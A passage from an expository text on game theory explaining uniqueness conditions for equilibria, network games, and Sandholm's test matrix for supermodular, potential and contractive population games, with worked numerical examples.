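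To guarantee a single equilibrium, one can compare the sizes of the entries in the Jacobian as well. The condition, known as diagonal dominance, is that for every player i and at every profile

−∂²uᵢ/∂xᵢ² > Σⱼ≠ᵢ |∂²uᵢ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ|.

A player's own strategy must reduce their marginal payoff by more than all the others' strategies together can change it. The price game meets this condition because 4 > 1. In the search game the condition is 2xᵢ > 1, which fails when effort is below one half.

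To see why dominance rules out a second equilibrium, suppose that x and y are both equilibria. Let n be the player whose strategy differs most between them, and label the equilibria so that yₙ > xₙ. At y, player n could move down and does not want to, so n's marginal payoff there is at least zero. At x, player n could move up and does not want to, so the marginal payoff there is at most zero. Along the straight line from x to y, n's marginal payoff changes at the rate

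(∂²uₙ/∂xₙ²)(yₙ − xₙ) + Σⱼ≠ₙ (∂²uₙ/∂xₙ∂xⱼ)(yⱼ − xⱼ).

No other player's gap is larger than n's, so dominance makes this rate negative all the way from x to y. The marginal payoff must then be lower at y than at x, which is a contradiction.

Milgrom and Roberts give this argument for the largest and smallest equilibria of a supermodular game. If the condition uses absolute values, the argument doesn't need complementarity. They apply the argument to log profits, using prices for logit demand and the logarithms of prices for constant-elasticity demand. Rescaling a player's strategy with an increasing function preserves the signs of the cross-derivatives but can change their sizes, so a game may pass the size test on one scale and fail it on another.

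An older route to uniqueness goes back to Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*. Write gᵢ(x) for player i's marginal payoff. Lecture slides from the University of Pisa state the condition, diagonal strict concavity, as

Σᵢ (gᵢ(x) − gᵢ(y))(yᵢ − xᵢ) > 0 for any two different profiles x and y.

If x and y were two different equilibria, no player could gain by moving a little from one towards the other, so gᵢ(x)(yᵢ − xᵢ) ≤ 0 and gᵢ(y)(xᵢ − yᵢ) ≤ 0 for each player. The sum of these terms over all players is then at most zero, which contradicts the condition. When the Jacobian is symmetric, as in the price game, the condition holds if all its eigenvalues are negative at every profile.

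Both conditions have to hold across the whole strategy space. Hefti (2014), in *The relationship between stability and uniqueness in models*, uses index theory, a branch of topology, to reduce this to a check at the interior points where all marginal payoffs are zero. If the determinant of minus the Jacobian is positive at each of these points, the equilibrium is unique. In the price game, the determinant is 16 − 1 = 15. The method also requires marginal payoffs to push players inwards everywhere on the edge of the strategy space. The search game fails this requirement because marginal payoffs are zero at the corner (0, 0). That corner is a second equilibrium, even though the determinant is 4 − 1 = 3 at (1, 1), the only interior candidate.

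### Games on networks

Hefti notes that when each player chooses a single number, dominance means that the absolute values of the slopes of each player's best response add up to less than 1. In linear-quadratic games, whose best responses are straight lines, a weaker condition on these slopes is enough.

Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted*, introduced a widely used version, in which people on a network choose how much effort to make. Golub (2025), in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, writes player i's payoff as

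uᵢ = −½γᵢxᵢ² + (βᵢ + Σⱼ Gᵢⱼxⱼ)xᵢ,

where γᵢ > 0 measures how fast the cost of effort grows, βᵢ is the benefit of effort on its own, and Gᵢⱼ is the strength of the link from j to i. The cross-derivatives are the Gᵢⱼ, so the game passes the sign test if no link is negative. Dividing by γᵢ gives the best response b + Mx, with bᵢ = βᵢ/γᵢ and Mᵢⱼ = Gᵢⱼ/γᵢ.

The spectral radius of M, written ρ(M), is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If ρ(M) < 1, the game has exactly one equilibrium,

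x* = (I − M)⁻¹b = b + Mb + M²b + …,

where I is the identity matrix. Each term adds one more round of responses. The price game has this form, with b = (3, 3) and slopes of ¼, so its series is 3 + 0.75 + 0.1875 + …, which adds up to 4. The running totals are the prices from the iteration that started at 0.

Consider three researchers in a line, where the middle one works with both others. Let everyone have the same standalone benefit, b = 1, and let each link have strength 0.5 in M. The middle researcher's slopes add up to 1, so dominance just fails. But the spectral radius is about 0.71, so the equilibrium is unique. The middle researcher chooses an effort of 4 and the others choose 3. Effort in these games depends on a person's position in the network, as measured by Bonacich centrality, which counts all the paths leading to other people and gives less weight to longer ones.

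The two size tests are related through the choice of units. If the middle researcher's effort is measured in units √2 times as large, each row of slopes adds up to about 0.71 and dominance holds. For a connected network with nonnegative links, some choice of units makes every row sum equal the spectral radius.

When ρ(M) > 1 and efforts have no upper limit, Golub shows that the feedback grows without bound and there is no finite equilibrium. With a cap on effort, an equilibrium exists again, but there may be several. For example, with two players, slopes of 1.25, b = −1 and efforts between 0 and 10, there are equilibria where both players choose 0, both choose 4, or both choose 10. With b = 1, the only equilibrium is for both to choose 10, so a game can fail the size test and still have a single equilibrium.

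*A variational inequality framework for network games* (Parise and Ozdaglar, 2017) extends these conditions to curved best responses and to players who choose several things at once. The sign of the interaction affects how strong it can be while uniqueness is still guaranteed. Suppose 100 players are all linked with equal strength δ and own effects have size 1. If the players' efforts are complements, the paper's condition guarantees uniqueness for δ below 1/99. If they are substitutes, it does so for any δ below 1. The limit is lower for complements because they push everyone's effort in the same direction, so the feedback accumulates.

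One of their examples has two activities per person, with a term −βx_Ax_B in the payoff. The activities support each other if β is negative, as crime and drug use might, and compete if β is positive, as crime and education might. The cross-derivative between a person's own activities is −β, so the game is supermodular only if β ≤ 0 and the links between people are nonnegative. Whether the equilibrium is unique depends on the size of β, not its sign. In a symmetric network without links across activities, the equilibrium is unique if δ times the network's largest eigenvalue is below 1 − |β|. *Strategic Interactions in Science and Technology Networks* (2026) applies a similar model to people who produce both science and technology, again assuming that network effects are small relative to the convexity of costs.

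The size test also applies to very large networks. *Stochastic Graphon Games with Interventions* (2025) studies graphons, which describe the limit of a network as the number of players grows. The equilibrium is unique if the responsiveness of marginal payoffs to neighbours, multiplied by the graphon's largest eigenvalue, is smaller than the concavity of each player's own payoff.

### When the sign holds at some points only

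In races and tournaments, a rival's effort can encourage a competitor up to a point and discourage them beyond it. Parise and Ozdaglar model this with a best response that rises and then falls. In a two-player version with efforts between 1 and 5, a player who exerts effort x against a rival's effort z could have the payoff −½x² + x(1 + 0.5z(5 − z)), which makes the best response 1 + 0.5z(5 − z). The payoff's cross-derivative is 2.5 − z, so it passes the sign test only for z up to 2.5.

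The best response to 3 is 4, and the best response to 4 is 3, so (3, 4) and (4, 3) are equilibria. In a third equilibrium, both players choose about 3.56. None of the three has the highest effort for both players, whereas a supermodular game always has an equilibrium that does. Repeated best responses can also fail to converge. If both players start at the lowest effort, 1, and best respond simultaneously, they both move to 3, then alternate between 4 and 3 forever.

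A change in the cross-derivative's sign does not matter if it happens only at strategies players never have a reason to choose. If the 0.5 in the best response is replaced with 0.1, the best response peaks at 1.625. No effort above that level is ever a best response, so deleting those efforts leaves the equilibria unchanged. On the remaining range the cross-derivative is 0.1(5 − 2z), which lies between 0.175 and 0.3. Because it is positive, the reduced game is supermodular. Because it is smaller than the own effect of 1, the equilibrium is unique, with both efforts at about 1.53.

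## The matrix test for population games

The cross-derivative test raises one player's strategy and holds every other strategy fixed. This doesn't carry over directly to a population game, because the share of people playing one strategy can rise only if another share falls. The test for population games therefore uses only moves of people from one strategy to another.

### Sandholm's definition

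Sandholm calls a population game F supermodular if, whenever state y stochastically dominates state x,

Fᵢ₊₁(y) − Fᵢ(y) ≥ Fᵢ₊₁(x) − Fᵢ(x) for every strategy i below the highest.

Each strategy's payoff advantage over the one just below it must be at least as large at the higher state y as at the lower state x. If there are several populations, this must hold for the strategies of every population whenever y dominates x in all of them.

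This is the increasing-differences condition, with the population state in place of the other players' strategies. The inequality compares only neighbouring strategies, but it implies the same property for any pair. For example, the advantage of strategy 5 over strategy 2 is the sum of the three one-step advantages between them, so it can't fall either.

Checking the definition directly requires comparing infinitely many pairs of states. When payoffs are smooth, it is enough to check the signs of the entries in one matrix at each state.

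### The matrices Σ and Σ̃

The matrix Σ turns a list of shares into tail sums. With three strategies, it looks like this.

| Σ | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share above 1** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Share above 2** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying Σ by x gives (x₂ + x₃, x₃), so y dominates x when each entry of Σy is at least as large as the matching entry of Σx. Each column of Σ̃ represents a switch from one strategy to the next higher one.

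| Σ̃ | Move from 1 to 2 | Move from 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Strategy 1** | −1 | 0 |
| **Strategy 2** | 1 | −1 |
| **Strategy 3** | 0 | 1 |

If a share a of the population moves from strategy 1 to strategy 2 and a share b moves from 2 to 3, the state changes by Σ̃ times (a, b), which is (−a, a − b, b). The transpose Σ̃′ does a second job. It turns payoffs into one-step advantages, because Σ̃′F = (F₂ − F₁, F₃ − F₂). The definition then becomes

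Σy ≥ Σx implies Σ̃′F(y) ≥ Σ̃′F(x),

where ≥ must hold in every entry.

The two matrices nearly undo each other. Multiplying them gives

Σ̃Σ = [[0, −1, −1], [0, 1, 0], [0, 0, 1]] = I − Ω,

where I is the identity matrix and Ω has ones in its first row and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a list z by Ω therefore puts the sum of z in the first position and zeros in the rest. If z is the difference between two population states, its entries add up to zero, because whatever some strategies gain the others lose. Then Ωz = 0, and so Σ̃Σz = z.

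For example, the change from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) is z = (−0.2, −0.1, 0.3). Its tail sums are 0.2 and 0.3, and multiplying them by Σ̃ gives z again.

With n strategies, Σ has n − 1 rows and Σ̃ has n − 1 columns, and the same identity holds. With several populations, each population gets its own blocks of Σ, Σ̃ and Ω, and Ω still maps any change in the population state to zero because each population's mass is fixed.

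### The theorem

The payoff Jacobian DF(x) has one row and one column for each strategy. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the payoff to strategy i changes with the share xⱼ. Sandholm's theorem states that a population game with continuously differentiable payoffs is supermodular exactly when the test matrix

Σ̃′DF(x)Σ̃

has no negative entry at any state x.

The entry in row i and column j of the test matrix is the rate at which the payoff advantage of strategy i + 1 over strategy i changes as people move from strategy j to strategy j + 1. With several populations, the column also identifies the population that moves, and the row also identifies the population whose payoffs change. Suppose buyers and sellers each have three strategies, and the entry for buyers moving from strategy 1 to 2 and sellers comparing strategy 3 with 2 is 0.5. If a mass of 0.01 of buyers makes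 this move, the advantage of strategy 3 over strategy 2 for sellers rises by about 0.005. The theorem requires every entry to be zero or positive, including those for the effect of a population's moves on its own payoffs.

### The proof

Suppose first that the game is supermodular, and take a state x in which every strategy has some users. Moving a small share ε from strategy j to strategy j + 1 gives a state that dominates x, so the advantage of strategy i + 1 over strategy i does not fall. Dividing the change in this advantage by ε and letting ε shrink to zero gives entry (i, j) of the test matrix, which can't be negative because it is a limit of nonnegative numbers.

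This leaves the states in which some strategy has no users. Each has states arbitrarily close to it in which every strategy has users. Since the derivatives are continuous, a negative entry at a state with an unused strategy would also be negative at some of these nearby states, which the argument has already ruled out.

For the other direction, suppose that the test matrix never has a negative entry, and let y dominate x. Write z = y − x and follow the straight line from x to y, which consists of the states x + tz as t goes from 0 to 1. Each point on this line is a weighted average of x and y, so it is a population state. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the change in payoffs is the integral of their rate of change along the line:

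F(y) − F(x) = ∫₀¹ DF(x + tz) z dt.

Multiply both sides by Σ̃′ to get the change in the one-step advantages. Then replace z with Σ̃Σz, which is the same thing because z conserves mass:

Σ̃′(F(y) − F(x)) = ∫₀¹ [Σ̃′DF(x + tz)Σ̃] Σz dt.

The expression in square brackets is the test matrix at a state on the line, so it has no negative entries. The vector Σz = Σy − Σx also has no negative entries, because y dominates x. Their product is therefore nonnegative at every t, and so is the integral. So every one-step advantage is at least as large at y as at x, which is the definition of a supermodular game.

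Put simply, if each one-step move helps higher strategies relative to lower ones, a whole upward shift made up of such moves does too.

### What the test matrix leaves out

Payoffs in a population game are defined only for shares that add up to one, so different formulas can describe the same game. In the game of technical standards, the payoff to strategy 1 is x₁, which equals 1 − x₂. The first formula gives the Jacobian [[1, 0], [0, 2]] and the second gives [[0, −1], [0, 2]]. The test matrix has a single entry here, which is 3 in both cases because the payoff advantage of strategy 2 over strategy 1 is 2x₂ − x₁ = 3x₂ − 1 under either formula.

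Two kinds of payoff term also have no effect on the test matrix. The first adds the same amount to every strategy's payoff, such as a public benefit that everyone enjoys whatever they choose, and this amount may vary with the state. The second adds a constant to each strategy's payoff, such as a tax on strategy 3, and the constant may differ between strategies. Sandholm's results imply that a smooth game's test matrix is zero at every state exactly when its payoffs are made up of these two kinds of term.

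Adding either kind of term to a supermodular game therefore gives another supermodular game. A tax can change the equilibria, but a shared benefit leaves them unchanged because it doesn't affect any comparison between strategies.

### Random matching

When members of one population meet at random to play a two-player game with payoff matrix A, payoffs are F(x) = Ax, and DF(x) = A at every state. One check then covers the whole state space. Entry (i, j) of the test matrix is a second difference of A:

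(Aᵢ₊₁,ⱼ₊₁ − Aᵢ,ⱼ₊₁) − (Aᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − Aᵢⱼ).

The first bracket is the gain from moving from i to i + 1 against an opponent playing j + 1, and the second is the same gain against an opponent playing j. The population game is therefore supermodular exactly when the two-player game has increasing differences.

With n strategies there are (n − 1)² of these inequalities, so 4 for three strategies and 81 for ten. The general definition of increasing differences compares every pair of a player's strategies against every pair of the opponent's. For ten strategies, that gives 45 × 45 = 2,025 inequalities, each of which is a sum of some of the 81.

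*Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games* (Golden, 2026) uses a stricter definition of supermodularity for finite two-player games, which requires all of the same second differences to be strictly positive. The paper also studies payoffs of the form f(i)g(j), where i is the player's own strategy and j is the opponent's. The second difference is then [f(i + 1) − f(i)] × [g(j + 1) − g(j)]. These products are all positive exactly when f and g are both strictly increasing or both strictly decreasing, so it is enough to check the values of f and g.

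### A game that passes

In a minimum-effort game, the result depends on the lowest effort anyone makes, as when a meeting can't start until the last person arrives. Suppose two people each choose an effort of 1, 2 or 3. Each gains 2 for every unit of the lower effort and loses 1 for every unit of their own, so the payoff from i against j is 2·min(i, j) − i.

| | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 | Opponent plays 3 |
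|---|---|---|---|
| **Player plays 1** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Player plays 2** | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Player plays 3** | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Gain from 1 to 2** | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Gain from 2 to 3** | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The gain from 1 to 2 rises by 2 when the opponent moves from 1 to 2, and doesn't change when the opponent moves from 2 to 3. The gain from 2 to 3 doesn't change at first and then rises by 2. The test matrix is therefore

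[[2, 0], [0, 2]],

or 2I, and the game is supermodular.

The zeros appear because an extra unit of effort raises a player's payoff only if the opponent's effort is at least as high as the player's new level. When the opponent moves from level 2 to level 3, for example, the gain from choosing 2 over 1 stays the same. Because of the zeros, this game fails Golden's stricter definition.

When a population plays the game, the advantage of level i + 1 over level i is 2 × (the share above i) − 1. The extra effort is worthwhile if more than half the population is above level i, so the best response is the population's median effort. At x = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the two advantages are 0 and −0.6. At y = (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), which dominates x, they are 0.4 and 0. The vector of increases, (0.4, 0.6), is 2I times the vector of tail-sum differences, (0.2, 0.3).

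The cost of effort does not appear in the test matrix. If effort cost 3 per unit instead of 1, everyone would choose the lowest level whatever the others did, and the test matrix would still be 2I. Passing the test shows that the incentive to move up grows as others move up, but not that it ever becomes strong enough to act on.

### A game that fails under every order

Now suppose that players earn something only if their choices match exactly, with payoffs of 1, 2 and 3 for matching on strategies 1, 2 and 3. The payoff matrix is A = diag(1, 2, 3), with these numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so F(x) = (x₁, 2x₂, 3x₃). This is the game of technical standards with a third standard added. Its test matrix is

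[[3, −2], [−2, 5]].

The entry in the first row and second column is −2 because when people move from strategy 2 to strategy 3, those still on strategy 2 have fewer partners, so its payoff falls while strategy 1's stays the same. The entry in the second row and first column is −2 because people who move from strategy 1 to strategy 2 raise strategy 2's payoff relative to strategy 3's.

As a result, the best response can fall when players switch to higher strategies. At the state (0.6, 0.35, 0.05), the three strategies earn 0.6, 0.7 and 0.15, and strategy 2 is best. If a tenth of the population moves from strategy 2 to strategy 3, the payoffs become 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45, and strategy 1 is best.

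Renumbering the strategies does not help, because some strategy must be in the middle, and the off-diagonal entries always equal minus the payoff from matching on that strategy.

| Order, from lowest to highest | Test matrix |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | [[3, −2], [−2, 5]] |
| 2, 1, 3 | [[3, −1], [−1, 4]] |
| 1, 3, 2 | [[4, −3], [−3, 5]] |

The other three orders are these in reverse, which only swaps the two diagonal entries. A game with two strategies has no middle strategy, so every two-by-two coordination game passes the test. With more than three strategies, every strategy except the lowest and highest produces negative entries of this kind.

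Both games have three equilibria in which everyone chooses the same strategy, one for each strategy. They differ in the payoffs when players' strategies don't match. In the minimum-effort game, a player on level 2 still does well against an opponent on level 3. In pure coordination, being one step away is as bad as being two steps away, so the order of the strategies doesn't matter.

### Potential games and contractive games

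Two other classes of population game also have derivative tests. These tests too use only mass-conserving changes in the state, so they can also be written as conditions on the test matrix. *Evolution in Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs* (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2005) proves that in all three classes, populations whose members respond to noisy payoffs end up close to an equilibrium.

In a potential game, a single function of the state captures everyone's incentives, rising whenever a few people switch to a strategy that pays them more. For smooth payoffs, Sandholm's condition is that the Jacobian is symmetric along mass-conserving directions, which is equivalent to the test matrix being symmetric at every state. That is, the effect of moves from j to j + 1 on the advantage of i + 1 over i must equal the effect of moves from i to i + 1 on the advantage of j + 1 over j.

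The diag(1, 2, 3) game meets this condition, and its potential is ½(x₁² + 2x₂² + 3x₃²). The game has seven equilibria: three in which everyone plays the same strategy, three in which the population splits between two strategies, and (6/11, 3/11, 2/11), where all three strategies earn 6/11. A game that fails the test for supermodularity can therefore still be analysed, in this case through its potential.

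The minimum-effort game is also a potential game, although its payoff matrix is not symmetric. Subtracting the opponent's effort j from a player's payoff doesn't affect the player's choice, and it turns 2·min(i, j) − i into −|i − j|, which is the same for both players. In effect, each player tries to get as close as possible to the other's effort.

A contractive game satisfies

(y − x)′(F(y) − F(x)) ≤ 0 for all states x and y.

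Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, call these stable games and show that, with smooth payoffs, the condition amounts to z′DF(x)z ≤ 0 for every mass-conserving change z. When a small group switches strategies, the payoffs of the strategies it adopts must not rise more, on average, than those of the strategies it abandons. In terms of the test matrix M, the condition is w′Mw ≤ 0 for every list of numbers w, a property called negative semidefiniteness.

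These conditions hold for different games. In the Rock-Paper-Scissors game below, a win gives a payoff of 2 and a loss gives a payoff of −1. In the last game, levels 2 and 3 get a payoff of 1 against an opponent on level 3, and every other payoff is 0.

| Game | Test matrix | Supermodular | Potential | Contractive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum effort | [[2, 0], [0, 2]] | yes | yes | no |
| Coordination, diag(1, 2, 3) | [[3, −2], [−2, 5]] | no | yes | no |
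| Rock-Paper-Scissors | [[−1, −4], [5, −1]] | no | no | yes |
| Payoff only against level 3 | [[0, 1], [0, 0]] | yes | no | no |

Kara, Martins and Arcak (2022), in *Population Games With Erlang Clocks*, use the coordination game and a Rock-Paper-Scissors game of this kind to show that neither the class of potential games nor the class of strictly contractive games contains the other.

The only smooth games that are both supermodular and contractive are those in which the advantage of one strategy over another never depends on what the population does. If w is a list of ones, w′Mw is the sum of all the entries of M. Contraction requires this sum to be at most zero, and supermodularity requires every entry to be at least zero, so in a game that is both, every entry must be zero. The conflict is clearest on the diagonal of M, which measures how a move from i to i + 1 changes the advantage of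 i + 1 over i. This advantage cannot fall under supermodularity or rise under contraction.

### Why only one of the tests needs an order

The tests for potential and contractive games work with any set of mass-conserving moves that can be combined to produce all the others. For example, *Convergence of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics in Contractive Games* (Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma, 2026) uses perpendicular directions of unit length instead of the columns of Σ̃. This changes the entries of the matrix but not whether it is symmetric or negative semidefinite. The test for supermodularity must use one-step moves up a particular ordering of the strategies, because the signs of individual entries depend on the choice of directions.

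In return, the test for supermodularity can be carried out one entry at a time, while the test for contraction has to cover combinations of moves. Consider the payoff matrix

[[0, 0, 0], [0, −1, 3], [0, 3, −2]].

When people move from any one strategy to any other, the payoff to their new strategy falls relative to the payoff to their old one, as contraction requires. But suppose a group leaves strategy 1, with two thirds choosing strategy 2 and one third choosing strategy 3. For each unit of mass that moves, the payoff to strategy 2 rises by 1/3 and the payoff to strategy 3 rises by 4/3, while strategy 1 still earns 0. Both new strategies gain relative to the old one, so the game is not contractive. The test matrix is [[−1, 4], [4, −9]], which is not negative semidefinite even though its diagonal entries are negative.

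With one population and two strategies, the test matrix is a single number, the rate at which strategy 2's payoff advantage changes as people switch to it. A one-by-one matrix is always symmetric, so every smooth game of this kind is a potential game. The game is supermodular if the number is never negative and contractive if it is never positive. The number is 3 in the technical standards game, which is supermodular, and −2 in Hawk-Dove, which is contractive. If strategy 1 earns 0 and strategy 2 earns x₂(1 − x₂), as in a club that improves as it fills up and then gets crowded, the number is 1 − 2x₂. It is positive until half the population has joined and negative after that, so the game is neither supermodular nor contractive.

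## Conditions that guarantee complementarity across several populations

When several populations interact, the test matrix splits into blocks, one for each ordered pair of populations. The block for populations p and q measures how one-step upward moves in population q affect the one-step payoff advantages in population p. D_qFᵖ denotes the derivatives of population p's payoffs with respect to population q's shares. For two populations, the blocks are arranged as follows.

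| | Moves in population 1 | Moves in population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Advantages in population 1** | Σ̃′D₁F¹Σ̃ | Σ̃′D₂F¹Σ̃ |
| **Advantages in population 2** | Σ̃′D₁F²Σ̃ | Σ̃′D₂F²Σ̃ |

The matrix's diagonal blocks describe effects within a population, and its other blocks describe effects between populations. The game is supermodular exactly when no entry is negative at any state. If buyers and sellers have three strategies each, each population has two one-step moves, so the matrix is four by four. Eight of its 16 entries describe effects within a population.

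With nonlinear payoffs, these entries change from state to state, but in many common models the form of the payoffs determines their signs at every state.

### Matching in a supermodular game

Suppose each role in a finite game has its own population, and agents meet in groups with one member from each population. If the finite game is supermodular, the resulting population game is also supermodular, a result Sandholm sets as an exercise.

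With three populations, let U(i, j, k) be the payoff to a member of population 1 who plays i against j from population 2 and k from population 3. If zₖ is the share of population 3 on strategy k, and each population has mass 1, the entry for moves from j to j + 1 in population 2 is

Σₖ zₖ [U(i+1, j+1, k) − U(i, j+1, k) − U(i+1, j, k) + U(i, j, k)].

The bracket is the increase in player 1's gain from moving up when player 2 moves up. In a supermodular game it is nonnegative for every k, so its average over population 3 is also nonnegative. With more populations, the average is over the choices of all the populations not being compared. The diagonal blocks are zero because agents never meet members of their own population.

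The converse also holds, because if the bracket is negative for some k, the entry is negative at the state where everyone in population 3 plays k.

For example, suppose a joint project has one participant from each of three populations. Each participant earns 3 if all three contribute, and contributing costs 1. If shares y and z of populations 2 and 3 contribute, a member of population 1 gains 3yz − 1 on average by contributing. The derivative of this gain with respect to y is 3z, which is never negative but is zero when nobody in population 3 contributes.

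Now suppose the project needs only two contributors and pays all three participants. A contribution matters only when exactly one of the other two contributes, so its advantage is 3[y(1 − z) + z(1 − y)] − 1. The entry becomes 3(1 − 2z), which is negative when more than half of population 3 contributes.

With two populations, the test matrix is the same at every state because there is no third group to average over. In the two-population version of the technical standards game, the matrix is [[0, 3], [3, 0]].

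### Building larger games from smaller ones

The test matrix is linear in payoffs, so adding two games with the same strategies adds their test matrices, and multiplying payoffs by a positive number multiplies the matrix by that number. Sums and positive multiples of supermodular games are therefore supermodular. Each population can have its own positive multiplier, because this rescales whole rows of the matrix without changing any sign.

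Suppose shops in two towns choose how long to stay open. Longer hours at other shops draw customers to the area, and the effect is stronger within the same town. A shop that opens for i hours earns i times its own town's average hours, plus 0.5i times the other town's average, minus a cost. This payoff is the sum of a game within each town and a game between the towns. With a mass of 1 in each town, the entries in the derivative test are 1 in the diagonal blocks and 0.5 in the others.

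As with one population, costs that depend only on an agent's own strategy and benefits that a whole population shares do not change the test matrix. For example, a supermodular game between shops stays supermodular if the city taxes long opening hours or holds a street festival that benefits every shop equally.

Removing strategies from a supermodular game also preserves supermodularity. If a law bans the second of three strategies, the remaining move from 1 to 3 combines two one-step moves, so each entry of the new matrix is a sum of entries of the old one. Fixing the behaviour of an entire population deletes its rows and columns from the matrix.

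A sum can also be supermodular when one of its parts is not, but only if the other part has a large enough positive entry wherever the first has a negative one. Positive entries elsewhere in the matrix do not help.

### Search, prices and arms races

Many models let payoffs depend on the population only through an average. In Sandholm's search model, agents choose an effort from 1 to n, and the payoff to effort i is

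Fᵢ(x) = m(i)·b(a(x)) − c(i).

Here a(x) is average effort, b is the benefit of searching when others search, m is a multiplier that rises with own effort, and c is the cost. When a small mass moves up one step, the average rises by that mass, so every entry in row i of the test matrix is

[m(i + 1) − m(i)]·b′(a(x)).

The product is nonnegative if m and b are both increasing or both decreasing, because its factors then never have opposite signs. The benefit function can have any curvature, and the cost function can take any form.

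The same form works with several populations. Each population can have its own m, b and c, and the aggregate can combine the averages of all the populations, as long as it does not fall when any of those averages rises.

In Sandholm's model of price competition, firms with no production costs choose prices from 1 to n. A firm that charges i sells qᵢ(x) units and earns i·qᵢ(x). Write ∂ for the rate of change as some firms raise their price by one step. The entry in row i is then

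(i + 1)∂qᵢ₊₁ − i∂qᵢ = i(∂qᵢ₊₁ − ∂qᵢ) + ∂qᵢ₊₁.

Sandholm assumes that a firm's sales do not fall when competitors raise their prices, and that this effect does not weaken as the firm raises its own price. Both terms on the right are then nonnegative. With the linear demand from the earlier price game, qᵢ = 12 − 2i + a(x), every entry is 1.

The second assumption is stronger than necessary. If qᵢ = a(x)/√i, the effect of competitors' prices weakens as i rises, but revenue is a(x)√i and every entry is still positive. The inverse-square demand qᵢ = a(x)/i² gives revenue of a(x)/i, so it fails here as it did in the earlier derivative test.

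Sandholm's third model covers both arms races and people who compare their consumption with others'. The payoff to level i is

Fᵢ(x) = r(i − a(x)) + u(i) − c(i),

where r is a concave function of the gap between an agent's level and the average. When the average rises, the advantage of level i + 1 over level i changes at the rate

r′(i − a(x)) − r′(i + 1 − a(x)).

This is nonnegative because the slope of a concave function never increases. With r(z) = 4z − z², moving from level 1 to level 2 adds 3 to r when the average is 1 and 7 when the average is 3, so an agent who is further behind gains more from moving up. If r were convex, being further behind would not increase this gain and could reduce it, so the entries would be zero or negative.

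Agents in two populations might compare themselves with a weighted average of both groups. Each entry is then the one above multiplied by the weight on the group whose actions change, so the game stays supermodular.

*Submodular Mean Field Games* (Dianetti, Ferrari and colleagues, 2019) gives a general version of these conditions for players who minimise costs. A player's cost may depend on the population through the average of any increasing function of the others' positions. Complementarity then holds if the cross-derivative of the cost, in the player's own position and this average, is never positive. For payoffs the sign reverses, so the effect of the average on a strategy's payoff must not fall as the strategy rises. This condition covers the search and arms-race models, as well as price competition when demand depends on the average price.

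The condition on differences also covers payoffs that jump. In one example, the cost of ending at position x is (x − τ)², where the target τ switches from 0 to 1 when the average reaches 0. The matrix test does not apply at the jump because the derivative does not exist there. But the switch changes the cost by 1 − 2x, which falls as x rises, so a higher average still favours higher positions.

### Choosing when to leave

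The condition for complementarity is particularly simple when players choose how long to stay in an activity, such as keeping money in a bank. *A Unifying Framework for Submodular Mean Field Games* (Dianetti, Ferrari and colleagues, 2022) studies players who can stop a random process at any time and earn a running profit until then. The game is supermodular if the running profit is higher when the distribution of players who have not yet stopped is higher.

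In a version with separate periods, let strategy i mean staying for i periods, and let sᵢ be the share of the population that stays for longer than i. Switching from strategy i to i + 1 adds πᵢ₊₁(sᵢ) to a player's payoff, where πᵢ₊₁ is the profit function for period i + 1. The test matrix has the slopes of these functions on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the game is supermodular if no period's profit falls as more people stay. The minimum-effort game has this form, with a profit of 2sᵢ − 1 for each extra unit of effort.

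### Workers and firms

Complementarity between two populations does not make a game supermodular if members of the same population get in each other's way. Suppose workers choose a skill level of 1, 2 or 3, and firms choose technology 1 or 2. Each population has mass 1. Let S be average skill and T average technology, and let payoffs be

- i·b·T − g·i·S − (cost of skill i) for a worker with skill i, and
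- j·d·S − (cost of technology j) for a firm with technology j.

The numbers b and d are positive, so better technology raises the return to skill, and a more skilled workforce raises the return to technology. The number g measures crowding. If g is positive, skill is worth less when other workers are more skilled, perhaps because they compete for the same jobs.

The advantage of skill i + 1 over skill i is bT − gS minus the extra cost. Moving a small mass of workers up one step raises S by that mass, and the same holds for firms and T. This gives the following test matrix.

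| | Workers move 1 to 2 | Workers move 2 to 3 | Firms move 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Workers: 2 over 1** | −g | −g | b |
| **Workers: 3 over 2** | −g | −g | b |
| **Firms: 2 over 1** | d | d | 0 |

With no crowding, g = 0 and the game is supermodular. It is also supermodular if g is negative, as when workers learn from skilled colleagues. If g is positive, the game fails the test however large b and d are, because b and d appear in different positions from g. Renumbering the skills from high to low doesn't help, because it reverses both the workers' moves and their payoff comparisons, which leaves the sign of −g unchanged.

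Without the crowding term, a game between one worker and one firm with the same payoffs would be supermodular. Crowding is an effect among workers, so it appears only when a player's payoff depends on the player's own population.

Let b = 2, g = 1 and d = 1, and let each extra skill level cost 0.5. The gain from one more skill level is then 2T − S − 0.5. If T = 1.5 and S = 2, the gain is 0.5, and the best response is skill 3. If S rises to 2.8 and T stays the same, the gain falls to −0.3, and the best response drops to skill 1. Here a higher population state lowers the best response, which cannot happen in a supermodular game.

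Although the game fails the test, it can still have both a low-skill and a high-skill equilibrium, the kind of multiplicity people often associate with complementarity. Suppose technology 2 costs firms 2 more than technology 1, so they prefer technology 2 when average skill S is above 2. In one equilibrium, every firm uses technology 1 and average skill is 1.5, for example because half the workers have skill 1 and half have skill 2. In another, every firm uses technology 2 and every worker has skill 3. In a third, a quarter of firms use technology 2 and average skill is 2.

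If b = d, the test matrix is symmetric, so the worker–firm game is a potential game for any value of g. If firms also crowd one another, with strength h, the bottom-right entry becomes −h, and the game is contractive when g and h are positive and 4gh ≥ (b + d)². For example, when b = 2 and d = 1, g = h = 1.5 just meets this condition.

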